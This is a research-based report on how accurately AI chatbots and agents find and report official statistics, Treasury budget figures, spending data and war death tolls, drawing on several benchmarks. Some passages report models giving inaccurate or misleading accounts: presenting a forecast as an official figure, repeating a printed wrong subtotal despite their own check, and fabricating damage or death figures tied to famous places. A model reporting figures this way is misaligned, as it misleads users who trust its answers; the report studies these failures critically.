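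The models also answered questions other than the ones asked. This could mislead a parent who asks whether enrollment at a certain community college has fallen since 2020. The model might find news coverage of a national decline and reply that enrollment fell by some percentage, with a link. The percentage may be accurate and the article genuine, but the college may have grown over the same years.

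When a chatbot takes a figure from an article about the wrong place, the mistake is hard to catch. Careful readers are most likely to open the link, find the number and conclude that the answer is right. To notice the mistake, they would have to compare the place in the question with the place in the article, and the answer may not mention that the two differ. Tyagi and colleagues found that incorrect information was difficult to detect in general.

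Substitutions like this are easy to make because a short question can fit many statistics. Tebrake's slides use the example of a request for "economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7. They list 20 sources a chatbot might draw on, from national statistical offices to commercial data sites, and 11 indicators it might choose, including gross domestic product, gross domestic income and several price indexes. If the chatbot doesn't name the indicator it picked, the user can't tell whether it answered the intended question.

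Directing models to the right material did not solve the problem in the IMF's test, and Tyagi and colleagues report that pointing models to the right sources and tools didn't improve the results. One plausible explanation is that data on individual institutions often have to be retrieved through a search form. A model given the form's address still has to choose the right institution, year and measure, the same difficulty that stopped Claude on the ONS page.

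### Headline figures just after release

The best evidence that search can work comes from *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well models estimate US economic figures before the government publishes them, rather than how well they report published ones. The models could search the web and gave a new estimate every hour. As a check, the researchers kept GPT-5 running for five days after the release of three closely watched figures.

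| Figure | GPT-5 before the release | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation, year to March 2026 | about 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment rate, March 2026 | 4.40% to 4.45% | 4.3% |
| GDP growth, first quarter of 2026, annualized | 2.1% to 2.3% | 2.0% |

For all three figures, GPT-5's answers moved to the official value within a day and stayed there with little variation. The figures didn't exist when the model was trained, so it couldn't have recalled them from memory. The researchers repeated the request hourly, so a single lucky search can't explain the result either. The new answers also replaced estimates GPT-5 had been giving for weeks, and its inflation answer moved by about 0.7 points.

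The prompt specified each statistic's name, its unit, and whether the change was from the previous month or from a year earlier. It also listed official sources, gave the rough size of a plausible answer, and instructed the model to use the latest revision. Users usually leave such details to the chatbot, and a question like "what is inflation right now?" includes almost none of them. The check also covered only one model and three of the most prominent statistics in the world, and five days is too short to show whether the model would find a later revision.

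The prompt also required a number every time, even before the official figure was published. That is reasonable in a study of forecasting, but someone who asks for March inflation a few days before its release needs to know that there is no official figure yet. If a chatbot answers 2.6 percent without saying so, it is presenting a guess as an official statistic.

GPT-5 cited mainly primary sources in a study by Zhao and colleagues, who collected 7,078 short explanations it gave for its estimates of figures for June to August 2026. Official statistical sources made up 62.1 percent of the 9,430 citations, and the most cited were the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The researchers counted the Institute for Supply Management, a private body that runs business surveys, as an official source. Two data aggregators, Trading Economics and Investing.com,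 made up 5 percent of citations, and Reddit made up 2.8 percent.

Only 12.1 percent of the explanations included the vintage of the data. The model wrote these explanations itself, so they may not match how it reached the number.

### What makes a figure easy or hard to find

In the days after a major release, nearly every page that mentions the figure gives the same number, because news agencies and data sites copy it from the official source. A model that chooses a poor source will therefore probably still get the right answer. Months later, after a revision, more pages may carry the outdated number than the current one.

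Old figures have the same problem, and fewer pages report them. Nellis and Furness often found the right ONS page among the articles a tool had used, but the search frequently ranked other pages above it. One was a House of Lords page that gave different figures for 1973, probably because it predated a revision.

Relying on such secondary reports therefore does little harm to accuracy in the first week but can do a lot later. The reports also tend to omit details that a reader needs to interpret the number. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that a reference period, a footnote about a revision, and sometimes even the agency's name can disappear before a figure reaches the user. America's DataHub, a US consortium that works on federal data, similarly reports that AI systems often miss context in footnotes and documentation.

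Chatbots may not mention that a source has been retracted or superseded. The OECD cites a 2025 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted scientific articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. The study didn't involve statistics, but a retraction is a stronger signal than a routine revision, and agencies usually mark superseded series less clearly than journals mark retracted articles. Models would therefore probably fail to mention that a series has been superseded at least as often.

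Secondary reports can be useful to chatbots, because a news article may state a quarterly figure in a plain sentence while the official page shows it only after a reader clicks a button. Agencies can reduce this disadvantage of official pages by publishing in formats that software reads easily. The OECD cites a test on government policy documents in which retrieval accuracy was 90.7 percent for well-structured text and 85.6 percent for a less structured collection.

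Search systems differ widely in how accurately they answer questions about recent events, so a question isn't easy just because it is recent. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tested two commercial search services on questions about fresh news. GPT-5.2's service answered 90 percent correctly, compared with 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. *LiveNewsBench* cautions that it couldn't control how much each service searched, so the scores don't fairly rank the models themselves, but users get their answers from the service as a whole.

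A chatbot can also have a search tool and not use it. *CIVI* (2026), a benchmark on benefits, eligibility and official procedures, separately measures how often a model searches, how accurate it is when it doesn't, and how often it reaches an authoritative source. Without such measures, readers can't tell from a low score whether the model didn't search, searched in the wrong place or misread the right page.

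The hardest figures to get right are those that no web page contains, such as some of the population breakdowns discussed earlier. Calculating them from survey data involves selecting the right records and applying survey weights, which correct for some people being more likely than others to be sampled. Mathematica's *Trusting your LLM* points out that most public benchmarks don't test these skills. It describes 35 questions built on records from the American Community Survey, a large US household survey, and compares models that only reason about the answer with models that can run code on the data.

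Chatbots may have less trouble with arithmetic than with choosing the right inputs. When Zhao and colleagues rechecked 652 calculations in GPT-5's explanations, 93.4 percent matched the model's stated result to within 2 percent. But a correct calculation still gives a wrong answer if it uses an outdated figure or data for the wrong county.

### Models released since mid-2026

The models in the Urban Institute's and Market Research Society's tests have all been replaced, and the version of ChatGPT that the IMF used probably has been too. Newer models are likely to make fewer of the same mistakes. The closest evidence on how much search helps them comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. It tested them on questions about SNAP, the US food aid program. Most of the questions were about government information other than statistics. The figures below are the percentages of answers that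 passed.

| Model | Without search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 58.9 |
| GPT 5.5 | 49.7 | 53.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 40.2 | 53.6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 36.2 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 47.4 | 41.8 |

Search raised the scores of the strongest models by about four to six points and helped some weaker ones far more. GLM 5.1 had been well behind GPT 5.5, but it gained 14.5 points and came within about three points of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lower with search, perhaps because content from poor pages displaced information from its training. Even Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, failed on nearly a third of the questions with search turned on.

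Better models can't remove every cause of error in the earlier tests. An agency may still leave two versions of a series online, and a local figure may still be in a database that ordinary search doesn't reach. Querying the database directly also remains difficult, as Lageweg and colleagues found with Dutch statistical tables.

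## How well do models find budget, spending and aid figures?

Most government budget figures are public, but many appear only in long reports or in databases that people search through a form. To answer a budget question, a model has to find the right document or record, read the right number in it, and often calculate something from several numbers. Some tests do part of this work for the model, which helps show which steps cause mistakes.

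### A test on Treasury reports

*OfficeQA Pro*, a March 2026 benchmark from the data software company Databricks, has 133 questions about the US Treasury Bulletin. The Treasury has published the Bulletin's tables on federal revenue, spending and debt since 1939, at first monthly and now quarterly. The archive contains 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers.

Each issue has 100 to 200 pages, and software has trouble with its tables. Headings are nested, so a reader may need three labels, such as "September 30, 1990", "currency" and "total", to interpret one number. Units change, and many tables have long footnotes. Issues from before 1996 are scans of paper. The Treasury also revises its figures, so the same statistic can have different values in different issues. For example, the December 2013 issue changed the figures for March, May and June printed in the September issue.

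Databricks tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, counting only exact matches as correct. Without any documents, all three scored below 3 percent. With web search, GPT-5.4 scored 11.3 percent and the other two scored 3 percent. Claude's score with web search is hard to interpret because the model used up its output allowance before answering in about 80 percent of cases. Databricks also ran the models as agents, which can take many steps and use tools such as file search and code. The agents averaged 34.1 percent when they had the whole archive to search.

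Models would probably do better on ordinary budget questions, because Databricks kept only hard ones. It removed questions that two older models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, could answer from memory, then those that agents built on both models answered correctly. The near-zero scores from memory are therefore partly a result of this selection.

The models' answers were also often roughly the right size. Counting answers within 5 percent of the true value as correct raises their scores from memory to between 17 and 24 percent. On one question about the federal debt ratio, models used figures from the White House budget office and the wrong definition of debt, but were off by only about 0.5 percent.

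One question in the set asks how much US spending on national defense differed between 1940 and 1953, after adjusting for inflation. A model first has to find an issue that lists monthly spending for 1940 and another that lists it for 1953. It must then add up the 12 monthly figures for each calendar year, as the question specifies, because the fiscal year ran from July to June at the time and would give a different total. Next, it looks up a consumer price index on the web, converts the 1940 total into 1953 dollars, subtracts one total from the other and rounds to two decimal places.

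With so many numbers to copy, small error rates add up. Suppose a model reads each monthly figure correctly 98 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it reads all 24 figures correctly is:

0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62

It would therefore fail more than a third of the time before it had calculated anything.

### Errors in finding, reading and calculating

Databricks separated some of the causes by helping the agents. In some runs, it gave them only the pages they needed, so they had little left to find. In others, it replaced the PDFs with text its own software had extracted (parsed) from them. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

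| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive, PDFs | 48.1 | 36.1 | 18.1 | 34.1 |
| Whole archive, parsed text | 54.1 | 56.4 | 29.3 | 46.6 |
| Right pages only, PDFs | 60.9 | 54.9 | 39.1 | 51.6 |
| Right pages only, parsed text | 66.9 | 65.4 | 46.6 | 59.6 |

On average, supplying the right pages added 17.5 percentage points and parsing added 12.5. Doing both added 25.5 points, less than the sum of the two, probably because an agent has to read scanned pages to search them, so parsing helps it find the right pages as well as read them.

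Even with both kinds of help, the agents got about 40 percent of the questions wrong. Most of these errors came from rounding too early or choosing the wrong formula, such as sample variance when the question called for population variance. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5's arithmetic was usually right, which is compatible with this result because a model can correctly carry out the wrong calculation. Agents also still took some values from the wrong row or column, and the parsed text left out charts that a few questions depended on.

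Databricks advertises an average relative gain of 16.1 percent from its parser. That figure matches the runs in which agents already had the right pages. When agents had to search the whole archive, the gain ranged from 12.5 percent for Claude to 62.4 percent for Gemini.

Databricks sells this parser, so its comparison with rival products deserves some caution. In a separate agent that Databricks built, the same three models averaged 50.4 percent with its parser, 38.4 percent with the open-source Docling and 31.1 percent with unstructured.io. Whichever parser is best, gaps this large show that a low score may reflect the text a model received as much as the model itself. Even the highest-scoring parser got two months wrong in a 1950 table of monthly spending from 1940 to 1943.

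Revised figures caused a different kind of error. Databricks told the agents to use the most recent figure, but they often stopped at the first plausible one. Attempts to force them to check for revisions often made things worse, because the agents searched in loops, reached the limit on how much text they could process at once, and lost track of results they had already confirmed.

The documents are hard for people too. Databricks gave three people who had helped write the benchmark 30 questions from a larger set that includes easier ones. With the whole archive, they got 34.6 percent right and averaged 31 minutes per question. Agents working from the same PDFs got 50 percent right in half the time. When the people had the right pages, their most common mistake was picking a similar figure, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing public debt. They also mixed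 up units and made typing errors.

### Scores since March 2026

Databricks publishes two sets of questions whose scores are easy to confuse. The Pro set has 133 questions. The full set has 246, which includes the Pro questions and 113 easier ones that agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had both answered correctly. A model that correctly answered every easier question and 63 percent of the Pro questions would score 80 percent on the full set.

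The labels aren't always reliable either. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (November 2026) lists 100 "OfficeQA Pro" questions but marks half of them as easy, so scores on that sample would look better than scores on the real Pro set.

Newer models have done somewhat better on the Pro set. In May, OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reported 50 percent accuracy for GPT-5.5, a record at the time, and 46 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.4. The two numbers probably come from different set-ups, because on the same test they would imply that GPT-5.4 scored only about 7 percent, far below the 36 percent it got with the scanned archive in March. Agentpedia, a website that covers AI models, gives 57.9 percent for Claude Fable 5 in a "vision-based" evaluation by Databricks, presumably meaning that the model was given images of the pages.

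These scores depend heavily on the software around a model, so they aren't a clean measure of progress. GPT-5.4 had already reached 56.4 percent in March with parsed text. Claude Opus 4.5's score changed even more without any new training. According to daily.dev's *Introducing OfficeQA*, it scored under 25 percent on the hardest questions when Databricks first released the benchmark. In a later agent with parsed text, it scored 46.6 percent on the Pro set, although Databricks had also corrected some of the questions by then.

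The official answers can also go out of date. Parsewise, a company that sells document analysis software, says that later bulletins supersede 15 of them. If that is right, a model that follows the instruction to use the latest revision loses marks on those questions.

In mid-2026, about seven months after the first OfficeQA release, Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* presented 90 new questions about a different archive, the Treasury's annual accounts from 1793 to 2024. The new questions draw on an average of 6.7 documents each, up from about two. One question asks for the average yearly rise in Medicare outlays between fiscal years 1990 and 1994. Each annual report also gives a revised figure for the previous year, and the model has to use the revised figures instead of those first reported.

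Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 37.5 percent on the new questions in their makers' own agent software. They averaged 52.8 percent in an agent that Databricks sells, which uses Databricks' parser. Fable 5 was especially wasteful in Anthropic's software, where it repeatedly tried to parse large numbers of documents, at an average cost of $37 per question.

### What a misread digit can do

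The newest study, *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, October 2026), tested ten agents on 70 questions about the same annual accounts. The agents had to find the right file in an imitation of Dropbox and read scanned pages through a separate tool. Each agent tried each question three times. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64.8 percent of its attempts right, Gemini 4 Argon 60 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 51.4 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra came last with 16.7 percent.

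About three quarters of the failed attempts gave a wrong number, and most of the rest gave no number. Misread digits caused 36 percent of the failures, more than any other problem. Models misread digits in 7 percent of answers from clear scans and 56 percent of answers from very blurry ones. In most of these mistakes, they confused an 8 with a 6 or a 9.

These proportions would be lower for modern budget documents, which have no blurry digits. Tambi and colleagues also based each question on a number they could confirm from the totals on the same page. This makes the answers reliable, but it makes faint figures more likely to be chosen.

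Many misreadings would be too small to matter in a political argument. On one question, the agents had to find the balance in the states' unemployment trust fund accounts in June 1945. The right answer is $6,679,298,407.45, but in 16 of 30 attempts they read a faint 8 as a 6 and answered $6,679,296,407.45, which is $2,000 too low.

A small error can do far more damage when the question is about a change. Another question asks how appropriations for the State Department's foreign relations accounts changed between fiscal years 1923 and 1924. They fell by about $27,000:

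$8,741,552.24 − $8,768,393.16 = −$26,840.92

In seven of 30 attempts, the agents made the 1923 total $90,000 too low:

$8,741,552.24 − $8,678,393.16 = $63,159.08

An error of about 1 percent in one total turned a cut into an increase. Anyone who asks a chatbot whether spending rose or fell should therefore look at both totals as well as the difference.

Official documents themselves sometimes contain mistakes. One question is how much the Census Bureau's outlays for salaries and expenses grew between fiscal years 1979 and 1980. The 1979 report prints a subtotal of $50,521,194.74, but the rows above it add up to $50,531,194.75. Growth is 9.13 percent using the printed subtotal and 9.11 percent using the corrected one. Tambi and colleagues count only 9.11 as correct.

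A reader could defend either answer if it came with an explanation, but the agents often didn't give one. Across the seven questions where the printed figure was wrong, 30 failed replies reported that figure even though the agent's own check had pointed to the right number.

Asking a second chatbot is a limited check because different models tend to make the same mistakes. For 62 percent of the wrong numbers, another agent gave the same number. Choosing the agents' most common answer would have produced a wrong number on 20 of the 70 questions.

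### Spending and health databases

Modern spending data usually come from a database, which avoids blurry scans. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data* (May 2026), Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues tested models on two US datasets. Their study came out of the US Digital Corps, a federal fellowship for early-career technologists. The datasets were USAspending, the Treasury's record of federal contracts, grants and other awards, and PLACES, a set of local health estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

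The study contains several accuracy figures, which come from three rounds of testing with different models.

| Accuracy | Round | Model | What the model received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% on USAspending, 2.1% on PLACES | 1 (July 2025) | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | The question |
| 5% and 0% | 1 (July 2025) | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, respectively | The question |
| 4.2% | 2 (July 2025) | GPT-4.1 | The question with more guidance |
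| 100% | 2 (July 2025) | GPT-4.1 | The question and the data |
| 18% | 3 (August 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 | The question |
| 95% | 3 (August 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 | The question and an MCP server |

In the first round, the models did badly on questions that called for a number, such as how much the health department awarded to nonprofit organizations in Texas in fiscal year 2022. They did far better on questions about methods and definitions. Both models answered all of these correctly for USAspending and 88 to 93 percent for PLACES. The definitions are in text on web pages, while the numbers are in databases that web search often can't reach.

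With PLACES, the models also confused the year the data describe with the year of publication. The CDC publishes most of the estimates two years after collecting the survey data, so the 2024 release describes 2022. When a question asked about 2022, the models typically looked in the 2022 release, which describes 2020.

In the second round, Mendoza and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to cite sources, to justify its choice of sources, or to use a named dataset, but none of these prompts helped much. They also asked it to write the database request itself, and only 17 percent of its requests were valid. But when they pasted the database's reply into the prompt, the model found the right number every time.

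Finding the data was therefore the main obstacle in this study, whereas reading it was a large part of the problem with the Treasury archives. This is probably because Mendoza and colleagues supplied a short, labeled reply that already contained the answer, while a Treasury page may hold hundreds of unlabeled cells under several layers of headings. A model that reads a clean database reply almost perfectly may still misread a budget table in a PDF.

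For the third round, the team built a server for each dataset using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets models call outside tools. On 10 new PLACES questions, Claude Sonnet 4 gave no figures without the server and answered all 10 correctly with it. With the USAspending server, it answered 17 of 19 questions correctly (89.5 percent). Of the other two, one failed because part of the USAspending service was down, and one was partly correct.

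Mendoza and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the overall figures of 18 and 95 percent, but both match a simple average of the scores on the two datasets. With the servers, the scores were 100 and 89.5 percent, which average about 95. Without them, Claude scored zero on PLACES and got seven of the USAspending questions right. If all seven were among the 19, its USAspending score was 37 percent and the average is about 18.

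The improvement is real, but the test conditions were favorable. Seven of the 19 USAspending questions were about methods, which models could often answer without a server. The other 12 depended on data, and Claude got at least 10 of them right. The team wrote both the questions and the servers, and set aside three questions that its USAspending server couldn't handle. These conditions may help explain why the results are much better than those of Lageweg and colleagues, whose models had to find the right Dutch table themselves.

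Some of the questions also lacked a single clear answer. One was about how much Georgia got for broadband from the Department of Commerce, with no period given. Another was about disaster spending by state, and its official answer begins with a statement that there is no easy way to answer it.

On the three questions that the server couldn't handle, Claude sometimes used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer, though it had declined to answer without the server. With the servers, it declined in only 3.4 percent of trials overall. In earlier trials without servers, ChatGPT refused 22 percent of the data questions and Gemini refused 80 percent, but those are different models, so the server may not account for the whole difference. Users may trust a wrong figure more readily when they see that a chatbot is connected to an official database.

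*FinRetrieval* (2026), a larger test that covers financial data, suggests which errors remain once a model can query a database. With database tools, the best system, a Claude Opus model, got 90.8 percent of the answers right. Of its 46 errors, 29 involved the wrong period, because the tools followed date conventions that their documentation didn't explain. Another nine involved the wrong series, such as gross production instead of net production. Government databases can cause similar errors, as the two-year lag in PLACES shows, so an agency that builds such a tool should explain its dates in the tool's instructions.

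### Foreign aid and claimed savings

The Digital Corps questions did not cover foreign aid or the savings a government claims to have made, but the errors in these tests would probably affect both. A total for aid to one country, such as US aid to Ukraine, can combine money from several laws and agencies. A model has to find every part and count it only once, and missing one program would make the total too low even if every other number were right.

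The model also has to choose between money committed and money paid, which can differ greatly. In the official answer to one USAspending question, the health and defense departments had the largest gaps between the two over three years, in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For military aid, totals for recent months can be incomplete even when the query is correct, because USAspending withholds defense data for 90 days.

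Claimed savings are harder to check because a spending database records only commitments and payments. When an agency reduces an earlier commitment, USAspending shows a negative amount. Some reductions reflect a project that shrank or cost less than expected, while others only correct errors. A model that added up the negative amounts and reported the total as "savings" would be citing official data for a claim the data don't support. Estimating savings also requires an estimate of what the government would otherwise have spent, which records of past payments don't contain.

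## What do models say about war deaths?

A death in a war may leave no record, whereas government spending leaves accounts that someone can check. The figures people quote for war deaths are therefore incomplete counts or estimates, and many come from governments and armed groups that want the number to be higher or lower. Models are trained on these figures and retrieve them again when they search.

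### How researchers count the dead

An official list of names records each person known to have died, usually from hospital and morgue records and reports by relatives. Outsiders can check individual entries, which makes a list harder to inflate than a bare total. But a list leaves out people whose bodies no one has found or identified, and many lists leave out deaths from hunger and disease. A list can also fall behind when fighting shuts the hospitals that supply its records. Some lists eventually become almost complete. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) cites one for the Kosovo conflict that researchers think includes nearly everyone who died. Compiling such a list is slow, and researchers mostly do it after the fighting has ended.

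An event database has one entry for each attack, with a date, a place and a number of deaths. Researchers compile these databases from news stories and reports by international and human rights organizations. One of the most widely used comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) and covers the world from 1989 onward. When UCDP's coders are in doubt, they choose the lower number, so its totals tend to be too low.

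Attacks that no one reported don't appear in such a database. According to one study that Vesco and colleagues cite, international news covered only 28.5 percent of the deadly attacks that insurgents began in Afghanistan in 2008. In Iraq, news reports often missed small incidents, but they were more likely than military records to include attacks that killed civilians, because the military mostly recorded dead combatants.

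Vesco and colleagues also asked UCDP's coders how far off the recorded numbers were likely to be. Their answers imply that when an entry records one death, the actual number is about two on average, and when it records 100, about 130. These figures are the coders' judgments and cover only attacks recorded in the database.

In a household survey, interviewers visit a random sample of homes and ask who lived there before the war and who has died. This can pick up deaths that no hospital recorded. It misses families in which everyone died or fled, and areas that are too dangerous to visit. The results are also imprecise. If interviewers visit one home in every 200 and learn of 40 violent deaths, the estimate is 8,000, and each death they happen to find or miss changes it by 200.

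The last method compares lists that overlap. Suppose a hospital has a list of 600 dead, a human rights group has a list of 500, and 300 names are on both. The hospital has then recorded 300 of the group's 500 names, or 60 percent. If it recorded the same share of all deaths, the total is:

600 ÷ 0.6 = 1,000

The two lists together hold only 800 names, so about 200 people are on neither. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make someone more or less likely to be on the other. The estimate will be too low if both lists miss the same remote villages, and too high if different spellings hide some of the matches.

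These methods can give very different totals for the same war. Vesco and colleagues cite a review in which estimates of excess deaths ranged from about 25,000 to 329,000 for the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and from 75,000 to 2.2 million for Cambodia in the 1970s. Some of the spread came from double counting and unreliable sources. Warring sides also report inaccurate figures. A study of almost 5,000 reports on the war in Ukraine found that Russia understated its own deaths by 30 percent and that each side overestimated the other's losses.

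### The ChatGPT airstrike study

The best-known test of a model on war deaths is Steinert and Kazenwadel's *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (2025), which examined whether the answer depends on the language of the question. They used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when they began. They randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from the Uppsala database. For each strike, they gave the model the attacker, date and place and asked how many people had died. One question was about a strike on the Nuseirat refugee camp on August 21, 2014.

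The researchers asked about the Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about the Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurmanji, a widely spoken form of Kurdish. The model translated each question in a separate conversation. They then asked it 50 times in each language and had the answers translated back into English. Native speakers checked a random sample.

On average, the figures were 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 percentage points) and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12). An earlier version, *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT* (Kazenwadel and Steinert, 2023), put the gap at 27 percent (±11), so both numbers have been reported for what is essentially one study.

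To get the "34 percent lower" figure, Steinert and Kazenwadel divided the difference between the Hebrew and Arabic answers for each strike by the average of the two, which makes the result less sensitive to extreme values. If the Arabic answers averaged 20 deaths, a 34 percent gap on this measure would put the Hebrew answers at about 14.2, which most people would call 29 percent lower.

GPT-3.5 also sometimes denied that a strike happened or described a different event. It did so 50 times in Hebrew and 52 times in Turkish, but seven times in Arabic and never in Kurdish. In Turkish it often mentioned 13 Turks who died in a cave, apparently a reference to captives whom the Kurdish militant group PKK killed in 2021. The main comparison excludes these answers. Steinert and Kazenwadel calculate that counting them as zero deaths would widen the gap to more than 50 percent. That is a large effect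 for about 50 of the 2,500 answers in a language, so the counts of these answers may cover only some of the strikes.

The choice of conflicts helps rule out the explanation that the model was trained on more text in some languages than in others. The attacker's language produced the lower figure both times, even though Turkish has far more speakers than Kurmanji and Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic.

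To find the cause, Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up Arabic news reports from the day of each Israeli strike and the three days after it. The death tolls in those reports matched the Uppsala database, but GPT-3.5's figures were significantly higher in both Arabic and Hebrew. On average, the Hebrew answers were closer to the published record than the Arabic ones, though still too high. The study is easy to misread as showing that the model understated deaths in Hebrew and gave accurate figures in Arabic.

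Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model couldn't connect a particular strike to its own death toll. It may have supplied a number that often appears near similar words, such as the toll of a more famous attack or a running total for a whole war. Famous attacks tend to be deadly, which would raise the figures, and they get more coverage in the language of the people attacked, which would raise the figures further in that language. Where coverage is thin, the model may have had no reported toll to learn from. For the 50 Turkish strikes, the researchers found only one Turkish news report that gave a death toll, and it reported one death where the Uppsala database has five.

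The answers also differed when the researchers asked what had happened in each strike. The Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as the Hebrew ones, and mentioned children being killed six times as often. The Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and the size of this gap can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated part of the test on GPT-4 with ten strikes from each conflict and found the same pattern, though GPT-4 denied fewer strikes and gave fewer exact figures. Neither test involved web search, which many chatbots now use for such questions. The researchers also chose the wording and the role they gave the model ("an expert of quantitative military history") partly because these produced more exact numbers, so an ordinary user in 2023 would probably have received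 vaguer answers.

### Two ways that language can change a figure

A model that answers from memory draws on text that differs between languages, as in the airstrike study. Web search should help, because the model can read a report about the right strike. But the search may favor sources in the user's language.

*Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2024) tested this second possibility with 170 documents about an invented festival and an invented war. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't have learned about them in training. The documents were in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, and different versions contradicted each other.

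Eight document-ranking systems filled 68 percent of the top ten places with documents in the language of the question. The share would have been about 20 percent if language had made no difference. The researchers then gave language models two conflicting documents in different languages. When one was in the language of the question, the models based 42 percent of their answers on it and 30 percent on the other. Only 9 percent of answers drew on both, although a person asking about a disputed figure would usually need both. When neither document was in the language of the question, the models tended to rely on the one in the more widely used language, such as English.

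Sharma and colleagues tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on a small collection that included no disputed death tolls. Commercial search engines use many signals besides language, and a chatbot can translate a question and search again. The study shows how a language gap could persist in a chatbot that searches, but not how large that gap is today.

Wikipedia probably contributes to both problems, since models train on it and retrieve from it. Volunteers write each language edition separately, so their figures can differ. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared tables on mountains, lakes and other geography. The Chinese edition gave K2's death rate as 29.5 percent and the Italian edition as 26.5 percent. The German edition listed 80 deaths and 302 ascents, which comes to about the same rate as the Italian.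 Cappa and colleagues attribute such differences partly to editions being updated at different times. The study didn't cover war death tolls, but they probably vary too, since a mountain's death rate can vary by three points without any political dispute.

Studies of how Wikipedia covers wars have looked mostly at wording. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) measured how powerful and active each side appeared in articles on 158 wars in 20 language editions. Editions differed systematically on wars involving their own language community, with some making their own side look stronger and others making it look weaker. They differed much less on other wars. Readers therefore can't correct for an edition's slant by assuming that it always favors its own side.

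Sources in a single language can differ just as much. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass, 2025) analyzed more than 14,000 English-language articles from the first year of the Gaza war. The New York Times, the BBC and CNN disproportionately used language that cast doubt on casualty figures, such as "allegedly", for Palestinian victims. The pattern was weak or absent in Al Jazeera English. Some of that caution may be justified, because reporters couldn't freely enter Gaza to check the numbers. But a model that summarizes one outlet may repeat the outlet's doubts along with its figure, so a user who asks in English could get a different impression depending on which outlet the search finds.

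### When naming a place leads models to report damage

*Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, November 2026) shows that a famous event can still override the evidence in current models' answers. The researchers asked 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whether satellite and aerial images showed buildings that a disaster had damaged. The images came in pairs from 43 disasters, with one taken before the disaster, when every building was intact, and the other showing the damage.

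In some runs, the researchers added one sentence that named a place but did not mention a disaster. The table shows the average rate at which the 27 models reported damage.

| Place named in the prompt | Intact buildings | Damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |
| The place where the disaster happened | 12.6% | 72.7% |

When the prompt also gave the date of the disaster, false reports of damage rose to 21.6 percent. Prompts naming the port of Beirut, where an explosion killed many people in 2020, had one of the largest effects.

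The errors seem to come from what models have learned about past disasters. In models with public weights, naming the place and date raised false reports more for disasters the models had learned more about, and not at all for recent disasters they didn't recognize. When users wrote in languages with large Wikipedia editions, the increase was 10.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points in languages with small ones.

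War had a similar effect even when the prompt named no place. Chen and colleagues showed the models images of undamaged residential areas in 34 countries and separately asked where each area was. When models with public weights wrongly placed an area from a peaceful country in a conflict zone, they reported damage 19.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.9 percent when they placed it in another peaceful country. The conflict zone they named was usually Ukraine.

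These tests asked models to judge pictures, usually with a yes or no, and most of the disasters were not wars, so the results don't measure how models report deaths. The mistakes are similar, however. GPT-3.5 apparently gave small airstrikes the death tolls of famous ones, and these much newer models reported damage in places where they had learned that damage once occurred. A chatbot that reads about a minor strike on a heavily bombed city could conceivably make the same mistake with deaths, but that would need a separate test.

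Naming the place and date raised false reports by 6.6 percentage points even when Chen and colleagues put the true share of damaged buildings in the prompt. Telling the models to rely only on the image cut the effect from 14.5 points to 3.3, but made them miss far more of the real damage. Telling a chatbot to be cautious about war deaths could similarly make it doubt accurate reports as well as false ones.

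### Deaths in Gaza

The war in Gaza began after a Hamas-led attack on Israel killed about 1,200 people on October 7, 2023. The Gaza Health Ministry has published a running count of Palestinian deaths since then. On December 5, 2026, the count was 74,812, according to a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, titled *İsrail'in ateşkese rağmen Gazze'ye düzenlediği saldırılarda son 48 saatte 3 Filistinli hayatını*.

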